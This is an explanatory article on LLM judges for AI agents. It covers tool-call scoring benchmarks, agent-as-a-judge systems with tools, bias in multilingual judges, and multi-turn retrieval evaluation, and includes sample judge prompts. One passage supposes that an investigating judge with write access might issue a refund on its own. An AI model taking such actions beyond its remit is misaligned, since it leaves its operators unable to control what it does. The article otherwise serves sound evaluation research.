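| Coverage | Required tools used / required tools = 3 / 4 | 0.75 |

The order score is 0.5 because the refund comes third, where the eligibility check should be. An agent that made all four calls but harmlessly read the policy before looking up the order would also get 0.5 for order, because the scores measure distance from the reference and not the damage a mistake could do.

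Six judges scored the same plans on the same four measures, with and without the reference. They could give only 0, 0.5 or 1. The match between judge and program on each measure is

match = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|

and the result for a plan is the average over the four measures. On the plan above, no judge could match the program by more than 87.5%, because 0.75 is not an available score. A judge that gave full marks for everything would reach 75%.

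### What the six judges added

Verma and colleagues report that, without the reference, all six judges matched the program 77% to 82% of the time on hard tasks. Individual pairs of judge and agent ranged from 69% to 85%, but averaged over the five agents, the judges fell between 78% and 80%. GPT-5.4 did hardly better than GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model. The researchers call this a structural ceiling that a more capable judge can't overcome.

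The ceiling can be compared with the match of a judge that gives full marks for everything. That judge's match equals the program's own average score for the plans, which the paper reports separately.

| Agent that wrote the plans (hard tasks) | Full marks for everything | Six judges without the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
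| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the judges added nothing. Gaps of about a point mean little, because the columns may weight the tasks slightly differently. The judges' prompt called for full marks unless there was a clear violation, and they mostly gave full marks. Without the reference, pairs of judges gave the same score 92.6% of the time.

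Verma and colleagues then changed the default to half marks. The match rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents but by no more than a point for the other three. So the original default explains part of the ceiling, but the judges still failed to reproduce most of the program's deductions after the change.

Showing judges the reference helped some and hurt others. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, improved and agreed with the program most. GPT-5.4's agreement with the program fell by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Most of the drop came from judging order, where Gemini's agreement fell from 80.4% to 64.2%.

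The drop is real, but its cause is unclear. Verma and colleagues think these judges followed the reference too closely and penalized valid plans with a different order. However, the program penalizes those plans too, so a judge that did the same should match it better. In two of their three printed examples, Gemini made the opposite mistake by giving full marks for order when it could see the reference. The paper describes the two prompts as identical apart from the reference, but only the one without it includes an instruction to accept any tool that plausibly helps. The cause hardly matters in practice, since a team that has a reference can use a program to do the comparison.

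Other settings made little difference. Turning QwQ's reasoning on or off changed its match by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed Qwen3 32B's match by at most 0.6 points.

A detailed rubric for each measure had a larger effect than either. It raised Qwen3 32B's match on Llama 3.3 70B's plans by 4.8 to 6.5 points compared with a short, free-form prompt. When QwQ judged SmolLM3's plans, the rubric raised the match by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. The default could also explain this pattern, because only the rubric prompt told the judge to prefer full marks. That instruction improves the match when most plans are good and reduces it when many are bad.

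### When the judge disagrees with the program

All these figures are based on the assumption that the program is correct. But the program doesn't check argument values, so a plan to refund 6,000 euros for the kettle would score the same as one to refund 60. The judges were also instructed to ignore values, so the study can't show whether a judge would notice the wrong amount.

The program is also too strict about order. In one example, a customer asks whether a card payment looks unusual. The reference calls calculate how unusual the time was, then how unusual the amount was, and then combine the two results. Llama 3.3 70B did the first two calculations in the opposite order, which is also logical because neither depends on the other. The program gave it 0.33 for order because only the last call was in the expected position. QwQ, the judge, was asked whether the order was logical and gave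 it 1.

Vague requests make this problem worse. If a customer writes "something's off with my order, can you sort it out?", several plans are reasonable, but the program accepts only one. Some of the decline on hard tasks may therefore come from judges accepting reasonable plans that the program rejects.

Verma and colleagues asked annotators whether they agreed with each of the program's four scores on 120 hard tasks. The annotators agreed with 92.7% of the 480 scores. Agreement was lowest on argument structure, at 82.5%, mostly because the program deducted points for extra arguments that the tool allows.

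Annotators agreed with the program about order in 117 of 120 cases, which seems to contradict the criticism above. But they saw the reference and the program's score before they decided, so anchoring could have inflated the agreement, as it may have done when TREC assessors saw GPT-4o's labels. Only one person reviewed each task, and the sample was chosen to include many imperfect plans.

The study also compares the judges with the human verdicts, but the calculation can't be right as described. All six judges appear to agree less with people than with the program, which would suggest that the judges were usually the ones in error. However, people changed only 35 of the 480 scores. Even if every change lowered a judge's agreement by the maximum, its average could fall by only 7.3 points, yet the paper reports drops of 7.5 to 10.2 points for four of the judges. Its advice to choose GPT-OSS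 120B for agreement with people is based on the same table.

So *AgentJudgeBench* shows how closely judges reproduce one strict scoring rule, but not how often they are wrong. To find out, a team could have people review a sample of disagreements without telling them whether each verdict came from the program or the judge.

### Judges that look things up

In an *agent-as-a-judge* system, the judge has tools and can open a file, query a database or visit a web page before it gives a verdict, so it doesn't have to rely on the record it receives. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit Zhuge and colleagues with introducing the idea, which studies before *AJ-Bench* had tested mainly on code.

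*AJ-Bench*, from April 2026, contains 516 recorded runs on 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, it replays the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge can then inspect. It scores how well the judge recognizes successful runs with the *F1 score*, multiplied by 100: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

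With tools, GPT-5 mini's average rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The choice of model still mattered, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested on a smaller set, improved with tools on search and presentations but fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks.

That 62.7 is only slightly better than the 62.0 a judge would score by passing all 129 file runs, 58 of which were successful.

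On presentation tasks, giving GPT-5 mini tools cut the share of successful runs it wrongly failed from 67% to 29%, presumably because it could then see the finished slides. The share of failed runs it wrongly passed barely changed, from 14% to 16%. Even with tools, DeepSeek passed 49% of the failed file runs and 57% of the failed database runs, which is far too many for a system meant to catch failures.

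Most of DeepSeek's mistakes came after it had obtained the evidence. On file tasks, it misread what a tool returned in about 56% of its errors and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in another 37%. In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each outside. The judge found the remaining copies, considered the strict reading of the task, and decided the agent's reading was defensible. Many people would probably agree, so a clearer task description might have helped more than a better judge.

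Letting the judge use more steps improved its scores, while extra reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini did best at medium reasoning effort, and DeepSeek did no better with its reasoning mode on.

Investigation is also expensive. Each office run needed its own cloud machine, and the researchers limited their main comparison to two judges with tools because of their budget, though they give no price per verdict. A shop can't replay yesterday's payments, so its judge would have to query the live records, which may have changed since the conversation. The judge's tools should be read-only, because a judge investigating a missing refund might otherwise issue it.

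For the file and database tasks in *AJ-Bench*, the correct labels came mainly from verification scripts, with a manual check. A team that can write such a script has little reason to pay for an investigating judge that passes half of the failed attempts. The judge is more useful for questions that nobody thought to write a script for.

### Dividing the work

A workable rule is to use a program to check whatever the team can specify before the run, an LLM judge to interpret the agent's words, and an LLM judge with read-only tools to verify factual claims that nobody anticipated.

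| Question about the kettle conversation | What should decide it |
|---|---|
| Do the payment records show a 60-euro refund for order K1042? | State check |
| Did the agent change any other order? | State check |
| Did it check eligibility before it sent the refund? | Program that reads the tool calls |
| Does the reply tell the customer that the money is on its way? | Judge |
| Did the agent take account of the closed card? | Judge with the whole conversation |
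| If the reply also mentions a cancelled subscription, did the agent cancel one? | Judge with read-only tools |

The programs should run first and pass their results to the judge. These lines extend the prompt for tool calls:

```
ADDED MATERIAL: Results of the program checks, with the time of
each check: {checks}
ADDED RULES:
- Accept the records shown in the checks as facts. If a check
  seems to reject a valid way of doing the task, write DISPUTED
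  and explain why.
- If neither the checks nor the tool results settle a claim in
  the reply, look it up with the read-only tools: {tools}
- Quote the record you found. If you found none, write NOT FOUND.
  Do not guess.
```

A person should review the disputed cases, because the check's author may have overlooked a legitimate alternative. The judge shouldn't be able to overturn a failed payment check by itself, however reasonable its explanation.

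The shop should run the judge even when the kettle run fails the payment check, because the judge can detect that the assistant told the customer the money was coming. The shop then knows that it must correct that message as well as refund the 60 euros.

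## Multilingual conversations: whether equal quality gets equal scores

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle and the assistant both write in Swahili. The refund has still failed and the policy still allows ten working days, so the judge's verdict should be the same as in English, but it could differ for three reasons.

The judge may misread the language. In Swahili, *tumerejesha pesa* means "we have returned the money", and *hatujarejesha pesa* means "we have not returned the money yet". Only the start of the verb differs, and a judge that misses it misunderstands the whole reply. The judge may also understand the reply but score it on a different scale, giving it a 4 where the same reply in English would get a 3. Or it may overlook something that matters only in that language or place, such as a form of address that sounds rude, or a reply in English to a customer who wrote in Swahili.

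To check whether a judge scores more strictly in some languages than in others, researchers show it the same answers in several languages and see whether its verdicts change. This test measures consistency, not accuracy, so it would miss a judge that accepts a false promise of a refund in every language. Catching that error requires answers that people know to be right or wrong, and catching a rude form of address requires native speakers.

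### Five judges and 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five LLM judges parallel material from five tasks, including question answering and summarization, covering 25 languages in total. They treated each judge's verdicts in different languages as if they came from separate raters and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa. They report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that LLMs are not yet reliable judges of multilingual output. The averages in their main table are lower, at 0.24 for right-or-wrong verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

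These values make the judges look less consistent than they were, because every answer in the test was correct. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in a question-answering task, but its kappa was only 0.14. These figures imply that it gave the same answer the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time, compared with about 95% expected by chance. GPT-4o had the study's highest kappa, 0.54, on a summarization task where its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had the same problem with correct answers in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* and warn that kappa can fall towards zero despite substantial agreement.

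Some of the inconsistency was real, though. Llama 3.3 70B rejected about a fifth of the correct answers in the question-answering task, and which ones it rejected depended mostly on the language (kappa 0.07). Judges' verdicts also matched their English verdicts more closely in European languages such as Spanish and German than in languages such as Telugu.

The test can't detect leniency at all. A judge that accepted everything would have been perfectly accurate.

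### Right and wrong answers in 23 languages

Liu, Fan and Fu (November 2026) ran a better test of consistency in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* They showed judges each of 311 exam questions in 23 languages, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, and asked whether the answer was right. They mainly studied Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text, and compared it with GPT-6.1 and Qwen3.8 27B. They also tested all three on summaries and on replies that native speakers had rated.

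| Measure | Jev | Qwen3.8 27B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answers: same verdict as in English | 93.4% | 85.7% | 97.8% |
| Exam answers: Fleiss' kappa across 23 languages | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Exam answers: balanced accuracy | 89.6% | 82.9% | 96.1% |
| Invented content in summaries: balanced accuracy | 85.9% | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Choosing the reply that native speakers rated higher | 74.6% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
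| Correlation with native speakers' ratings | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Cost of 1,000 exam verdicts | $0.03 | $0.16 | $0.82 |

GPT-6.1's kappa of 0.95 is far higher than any in the 2025 study. Better models and the even mix of right and wrong answers each explain part of the difference, so comparing the two studies can't establish how much judges have improved. Exam questions are also easier to judge, because a strong model probably knows the answer in any language. GPT-6.1 was the least accurate of the three on the summaries.

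Jev's verdicts changed most in low-resource languages, mainly from rejection to acceptance. It accepted about one in six of the wrong answers there after rejecting the same answers in English, compared with about one in fifty for GPT-6.1. Qwen made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting correct answers that it had accepted in English. The amount of text available in a language only roughly predicts these errors. Jev matched its English verdicts 77.5% of the time in Yoruba but 96.8% of the time in Albanian, although the dataset classes both as low-resource.

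Jev's probabilities can help a team decide which verdicts to trust. When Liu and colleagues kept only exam verdicts with a probability of at least 0.95, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 99.2%, but they lost 72% of the verdicts. When they instead sent the least certain tenth or so to GPT-6.1, accuracy rose to 92.7%. The same method made no difference when the task was choosing the better of two replies. These figures combine all the languages, so a team would have to check separately whether a confident verdict in Yoruba is as trustworthy as one in French.

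### The same answer with a higher score

Many tests of multilingual judges, including *MM-Eval* and *M-RewardBench*, use pairs of answers and count how often the judge picks the better one. *M-RewardBench* consists of pairs from RewardBench that professionals translated into 22 other languages.

A pairwise test can't detect a judge that gives equally good replies higher scores in one language than in another. Suppose a judge scores the same two replies in English and in Hindi, and the shop passes any reply that gets at least 3.

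| | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Hindi | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The judge ranks the good reply above the bad one in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is perfect. But the shop blocks the bad reply in English and sends it in Hindi.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when judges scored the *M-RewardBench* answers one at a time. The study tested four prompted judges and four *reward models*, which developers train to score answers numerically and often use to train other models. The prompted judges' average scores for the same content differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers in Hindi and Hebrew scored near the top, and those in French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom.

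To measure the practical effect, Zhou and colleagues set one pass mark for all languages at the median score. The share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though the judges usually picked the better answer in more than 90% of pairs. One reward model passed 23% of safety-related answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. One user asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepted the premise. The model scored that answer lower than the better one in both languages, but it failed the pass mark only in English.

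Two newer judges behaved similarly. The share of passing answers differed between languages by 14 to 20 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and by 30 to 33 for Qwen3 32B. Zhou and colleagues call these models frontier judges, but that label is too strong for GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. These results don't establish whether the strongest judges of late 2026 have the same bias.

Any polishing by translators can't explain the pattern, because the French and Italian versions would have benefited too. Uncertainty is at best part of the cause. Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges give higher scores when they are less certain, and across languages the reward models did score text higher when it was less predictable to them. But within a single language, harder chat answers mostly got lower scores, and the language still helped predict the score after the researchers accounted for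 predictability.

Not all judges are more lenient in low-resource languages. In the tests by Mehrabi and colleagues, the average difference between English and low-resource languages ranged from 0.13 points in favour of the low-resource languages to 0.21 in favour of English, depending on the prompt. Qwen's tendency to reject correct exam answers is also a bias towards strictness. The "lower-resource" languages that Zhou and colleagues found judges to be most generous towards, such as Hindi and Hebrew, have far more text online than most African languages, so a shop can't use those results to predict how its judge will score Swahili. It has to measure the shift for its own judge and can then correct the scores by language.

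### Agreement with people in Indian languages

Parallel answers show how a judge's verdicts change with the language, but not whether native speakers would agree with those verdicts. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected about 90,000 human judgments of answers in ten Indian languages and compared them with GPT-4's. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, half of them about local culture. One was why, in Telugu tradition, a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child.

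| Task | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Scoring one answer | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Scoring one answer, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Scoring one answer, other questions | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another when it compared two answers, but much less well when it scored a single answer. Its scores agreed least with people's in Bengali and Odia. People agreed with one another about equally well in all ten languages, so the low agreement in those two is probably due to GPT-4's scoring rather than to answers that were harder to score.

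Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 missed both grammatical mistakes and invented facts, and generally scored answers too high. When people thought both answers in a pair contained invented facts, GPT-4 still chose a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for the people. Choosing a winner in a pairwise comparison therefore doesn't reveal whether both answers are bad.

Newer judges agree well with native speakers on simpler questions. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma 4 31B classified whether replies were refusals, and one native speaker per language then checked 320 of its labels. Kappa was 0.91 in Hindi, 0.87 in Bengali and 0.85 in Tamil. Agreement was lower in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 labels. In all 68 cases, Gemma had labelled the reply a refusal and the reviewer thought the model had complied. Four of the 16 prompts accounted for 46 of the rejected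 labels, so a few difficult requests can lower a judge's measured agreement for a whole language. The reviewers also saw Gemma's label before deciding, which may have inflated agreement in every language.

Deciding whether a reply is a refusal is much easier than scoring its quality, so these results don't overturn those from *PARIKSHA*. Earlier judges did less well on similar labels. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o labelled answers as safe, unsafe, refused or ambiguous, and its agreement with bilingual annotators averaged a kappa of 0.64. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared three older judges with people on whether a model had agreed to write misinformation. Agreement was above 85% in most languages but notably lower in Igbo.

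The two newer studies closest to ordinary conversations are very small. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to categorize turns in medical conversations. Its agreement with people was 0.85 in English, 0.81 in Hindi and 0.80 in Telugu, based on ten conversations per language. *Script Gap* (2025) tested a judge on messages from patients who typed Indian languages and Nepali in Latin letters. The judge assessed whether a medical model had interpreted each message correctly, and it agreed with a person on 19 of 20 Hindi messages (95%) and 15 of 20 Nepali messages (75%).

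### How often researchers check the judge

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Of 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, 49 also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource" in the title or abstract, and 33 of those used a model to evaluate output in such a setting. The search didn't include the names of individual languages, so it probably missed papers about a single language.

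Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one of the languages they used it for. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight didn't check it at all. Three of those eight used the judge on output in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

The 23 include papers that checked the judge only in the language where that was easiest. One built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey doesn't count how many papers checked every language they judged. The published counts don't establish the survey's conclusion that validation is still mostly done in English, though it may well be true.

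The survey recommends that researchers validate a judge in each language where they use it, and have people grade at least a small sample in low-resource languages. Researchers should also consider whether an older metric would work as well. They should check cultural knowledge and specialist subjects separately, because a judge that handles Yoruba well may still be unreliable on Nigerian law. The survey also advises them to report which people they compared the judge with, since speakers of different dialects can disagree about the same text.

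For a shop, the first two matter most, because an older metric usually needs a reference answer, which live conversations don't have.

### English instructions or translated ones?

Translating the judge prompt into Swahili costs money and can introduce mistakes, so English is the better default unless translation improves the verdicts.

Liu and colleagues gave Jev the same tasks with English and translated instructions, and translation did not improve its accuracy. Balanced accuracy on the exam answers was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones. Accuracy at choosing the better of two replies was 67.4% with English instructions and 67.0% with translated ones. The translated prompts also used 14% to 39% more tokens.

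The larger study by Mehrabi and colleagues, from October 2026, suggests that the answer depends on the judge. They tested nine prompting strategies on four open judges in 27 languages, which produced more than a million scores. Most of the material was correct, human-written answers. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of strategy explained only 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from strategies affecting judges differently. Translating the instructions raised the average score that Gemma 3 27B gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse 32B's by 0.32. In Yoruba, it lowered Aya's by 2.16.

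Gemma's increase may have little to do with language. With the plain English prompt, it gave correct answers an average score of only 2.29 out of 5, and all the other strategies brought its scores into line with those of the other judges. Any change to the prompt might have had the same effect. Native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts, so Aya may have been given poorly translated Yoruba.

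Agreement with human ratings is a better basis for choosing a strategy than how high the scores are. The study's only non-English human ratings were for translations into African languages. The table shows the correlation between those ratings and each judge's scores.

| What the prompt did | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the judge the role of an expert in the language | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
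| Named the language, with instructions in English | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Gave all instructions in the target language | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Had the judge translate the text into English first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Translated instructions did slightly better than English ones for three judges and much worse for Aya. The expert role, also in English, was the best of these four for every judge except Gemma. A team can try the expert role by adding one sentence to the prompt.

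All four judges did worse on English translations than on the original text. That makes sense for this task, because translation can hide the awkward grammar the judge is supposed to detect. The loss might be smaller if the judge were checking whether a reply gives the right time limit. But a mistranslated "not" would still reverse the verdict, and nothing in the translation would reveal the error.

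The prompt that named the language also told the judge not to mark an answer down for being in a language other than English. Low-resource languages scored 0.13 points higher than English under this prompt, while English scored 0.10 points higher under the plain one. The instruction may have replaced a small penalty for low-resource languages with a small bonus. Only one of the nine strategies had a larger gap, which contradicts Mehrabi and colleagues' description of this one as the most balanced.

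They also report that step-by-step reasoning gave the most even scores across languages, but they didn't use it on translations, where scores varied most. On summaries alone, scores varied by 2.1% across languages with reasoning and 2.5% with a prompt that included example answers, which is hardly a difference. Fu and Liu offer slightly better evidence for a related instruction. Asking GPT-4o to explain its score raised its kappa across languages from 0.25 to 0.32 on question answering, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 on translation.

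### References, trained judges and native speakers' standards

In 2025, Doddapaneni and colleagues introduced *Hercule*, a judge trained to grade answers in other languages, such as Swahili, against a correct answer written in English. A shop's staff could write "A refund takes up to ten working days" once and use it as the reference for every language. The judge could use that reference to check whether a reply gives the right time limit, but not whether the reply is polite.

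Another option is to train the judge itself on many languages, as Pombal and colleagues did with *M-Prometheus*, a family of open judges. But when Zhou and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter version, its scores also shifted significantly with the language. In the Fu and Liu study, Aya Expanse, a general model built for many languages, was no more consistent than Qwen 2.5. Multilingual training may help a judge understand a language without making its scores comparable across languages.

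Neither approach gives the judge criteria for what a native speaker would find natural. *MENLO* (2025) provides rubrics for this, along with native speakers' ratings of 6,423 pairs of replies in 47 language varieties, including several kinds of Spanish. It divides native-like quality into fluency, tone, tone suited to the place, and facts that are right for the place. For example, a reply about refunds to a customer in Kenya could be fluent and friendly but mention a bank service that doesn't exist there.

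These qualities are hard for judges to score, even with a rubric. The last two quality measures in the Jev table come from *MENLO*. The three judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.3 with native speakers' ratings, though the judges picked the preferred reply in 72% to 75% of pairs. Differences between human raters may explain part of the low correlation, because Liu and colleagues calculated it from individual people's ratings and pooled all languages. Still, a team that wants to know which of two chatbots sounds more natural in Swahili should have the judge compare their replies instead of scoring them separately.

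The rubrics also need adapting. On the cultural relevance rubric, a culturally neutral reply scores 3 out of 5, and only replies that show an understanding of local culture score higher. A message about a failed refund should probably be neutral, but a shop that used this rubric unchanged would give its assistant a higher score for adding an unnecessary cultural reference, such as a proverb.

### Voting across languages

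If a judge gives different verdicts in different languages, a team could translate each reply into several languages and take a majority vote. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | One language | Vote across languages | Disagreements fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
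| What a pronoun refers to | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| Story endings | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| Specialist knowledge | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

Voting helped slightly on three of these tasks but left the judge no more accurate than guessing on the other two. A vote works only if most of the verdicts are right, and translation can also remove what the question depends on. In one item, a bag rips when a boy puts a toy inside "because it was too flimsy", and the judge must decide whether "it" means the bag or the toy. In a language with grammatical gender, the pronoun's gender may reveal the answer, or a mistranslation may change it.

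The last column shows the method that Fu and Lu propose instead. The judge translates the answer into other languages and judges each version separately. If the verdicts differ too much, it reads all the verdicts and the reasons for them, then judges again. This takes up to three rounds and requires no training. It improved stronger judges too, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on cause and effect from 85.5% to 88.6%.

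Rounds after the third made the judge more consistent but less accurate, because it had learned from its own earlier verdicts, including the wrong ones. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a team shouldn't choose a judge for its consistency alone.

The argument that different languages contribute different insights is weaker. Fu and Lu support it by counting an answer as solved if the judge got it right in at least one language. But a judge that flipped a coin in each of four languages would solve 94% of the answers by that standard. They do show that repeated verdicts in a single language solve fewer, but repeating a language also gives the judge fewer chances to be right by luck.

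A vote among different models in the same language avoids the translations. Fu and Liu combined three open models this way and report that the vote was more consistent than the least consistent model. But according to their tables, it was more consistent than the most consistent model in only 2 of 10 comparisons.

### What another language adds to the base prompt

These lines add to the material, criteria and scale of the base prompt and replace its output format. The instructions stay in English.

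```
ROLE: You are a native speaker of {language} who handles
customer service in {country}.
ADDED MATERIAL: The language, variety and script of the
customer's last message: {language_details}
ADDED CRITERIA:
- The reply is in the customer's language and script, unless the
  customer asked for another. Names and technical terms may stay
  in the original.
- The form of address, dates, currency and bank services are
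  right for {country}. Neutral wording is fine.
- Fail the reply for a language mistake only if it changes the
  meaning or would offend the customer.
SCALE: Also answer UNKNOWN if you do not understand the customer
or the reply well enough to judge.
OUTPUT: One sentence of reasoning that quotes the decisive words
in the original language. Then the verdict on its own line. Then
an English translation of the quoted words.
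```

The role comes from the strategy that did best for most judges in the Mehrabi study. The judge should reach its verdict from the original, so the translation comes afterwards, to let staff who don't read Swahili check the quotation. The prompt doesn't tell the judge to be equally strict in all languages, because a similar instruction didn't make scores more equal and the judge doesn't have the score it would have given the English version.

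A program can check the language of the reply before the judge runs, but it may mislabel text that mixes languages. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi text inside an English frame, a common language detector labelled 44% of the results as English. Many customers mix languages like this, so the judge should make the final decision on whether a mixed-language reply suits the customer.

The judge will return UNKNOWN only when it detects a difficulty. If it misreads *hatujarejesha* ("we have not yet returned") as "we have returned", it won't flag a problem, so the shop should add a few pairs that differ only in the verb form to its Swahili test set and check that the verdict changes.

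## Conversations that are several of these at once

A customer might write to a shop in Hindi over ten messages, while the assistant reads an English returns policy and sends commands to the payment system. A team may have tested its judge on long English conversations, on single answers from documents and on tool calls, but those tests don't show that it can evaluate this conversation, because combining these features creates errors that none of the tests contains. For example, a claim in the fifth reply may depend on a passage that the assistant retrieved for the second reply.

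### Many turns with retrieved documents

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) combines many turns with retrieval. Annotators held 110 English conversations, averaging 7.7 turns, with a live system and corrected the passages it retrieved and its replies as they went. Each turn, together with the conversation so far, became one of 842 test cases. On 159 of these, people compared replies by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B with the corrected reference answer. The table shows how closely four kinds of judge matched these people's preferences.

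| What the judge assessed | Correlation with people's preferences |
|---|---|
| Match with the reference answer | 0.33 |
| Faithfulness (RAGAS) | 0.01 |
| Relevance (RAGAS) | −0.03 |
| General quality (adapted from MT-Bench) | −0.17 |

Even the 0.33 is probably too high, because the calculation seems to include the reference answers, which people liked best and which match themselves. The faithfulness judge agreed well with people's ratings of faithfulness, but people also cared about other things.

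The relevance measure fails on follow-up questions that rely on earlier turns. A model reads the reply, guesses the question, and compares its guess with the real one. If a user asks who runs Apple and then types "its address?", a good reply leads the model to guess "What is Apple's address?", which is worded very differently from what the user typed.

Faithfulness scores are also harder to interpret in later turns, because the search gets worse. The best search method found 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions, but only 47% for later ones. The same reference answers scored 0.86 for faithfulness against the right passages and 0.67 against the passages the search found, and their lead over GPT-4o shrank from 0.17 to 0.02. A low faithfulness score late in a conversation may therefore be caused by poor search results.

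To handle questions that the documents can't answer, Katsis and colleagues combine two judges by a fixed rule. One judge decides whether the reply is a refusal, with over 97% accuracy. A refusal scores 1 if the documents lack the answer and 0 if they contain it. An attempt to answer an unanswerable question scores 0, and every other reply keeps its ordinary score. The rule works only if each question is already labelled as answerable or not, and live conversations don't have these labels.

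The successor, *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), has 666 test cases, also in English, and adds ambiguous questions. A new judge decides whether a reply asks for clarification, and it was right on 96.2% of 80 replies. The judge's prompt seems to contain only the reply, so it can recognize a clarifying question but can't check whether the customer has already answered it.

A 2026 contest used similar conversations. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which used GPT-4o mini to pick the most faithful of seven models' replies. On ambiguous questions, the chosen replies scored 0.37, although one of the seven models, Qwen3 235B, scored 0.57 alone on a slightly different version of the measure. The judge sometimes picked a confident answer over a request for clarification. For example, when asked when "the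 season" of *Grey's Anatomy* premiered, the system listed dates for several seasons instead of asking which one.

Bondarenko and colleagues also found that all 97 unanswerable questions in the contest came with no passages, so a program could spot them without reading anything. A real search usually returns passages, even if they are irrelevant, so the contest provides little evidence of how well a judge recognizes a justified refusal.

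### Documents and long conversations in other languages

*MEMERAG* tests judges on retrieved documents in five languages, but only with single questions. To build it, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label the faithfulness of 2,322 answer sentences in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi as "supported", "not supported" or "challenging to determine". Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.70 in Hindi to 0.88 in French, but was calculated from only 13 to 31 sentences per language. The annotators also saw possible evidence highlighted by a Llama model, which may have increased their agreement.

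Adding the annotators' guidelines to the judge prompt helped all four judges. The table shows their balanced accuracy across the five languages, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Plain prompt | With the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4% | 57.9% |

These models are old, and stronger ones would probably do better. Every question came with at least one relevant passage, so the test doesn't cover questions with no answer in the documents.

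*MIRAGE-Bench* (2024) covers 18 languages, but it uses an LLM judge to compare the models that write the answers and doesn't set out to test the judge. It also gives those models passages that people had already marked as relevant. Of the 33 papers in the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, only *MIRAGE-Bench* and one other are listed under retrieval.

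In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) tested judges on long conversations in several languages, without documents. They generated 38,400 casual conversations between chatbots and simulated users in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, and selected 600 of them, 100 per language, for people to label. The annotators marked eight kinds of fault, including self-contradiction, repetition and lack of empathy, and gave each conversation an overall score from 1 to 5. The annotators agreed on over 89% of cases on average, but agreement could not be measured for German and Spanish, which had only one annotator each.

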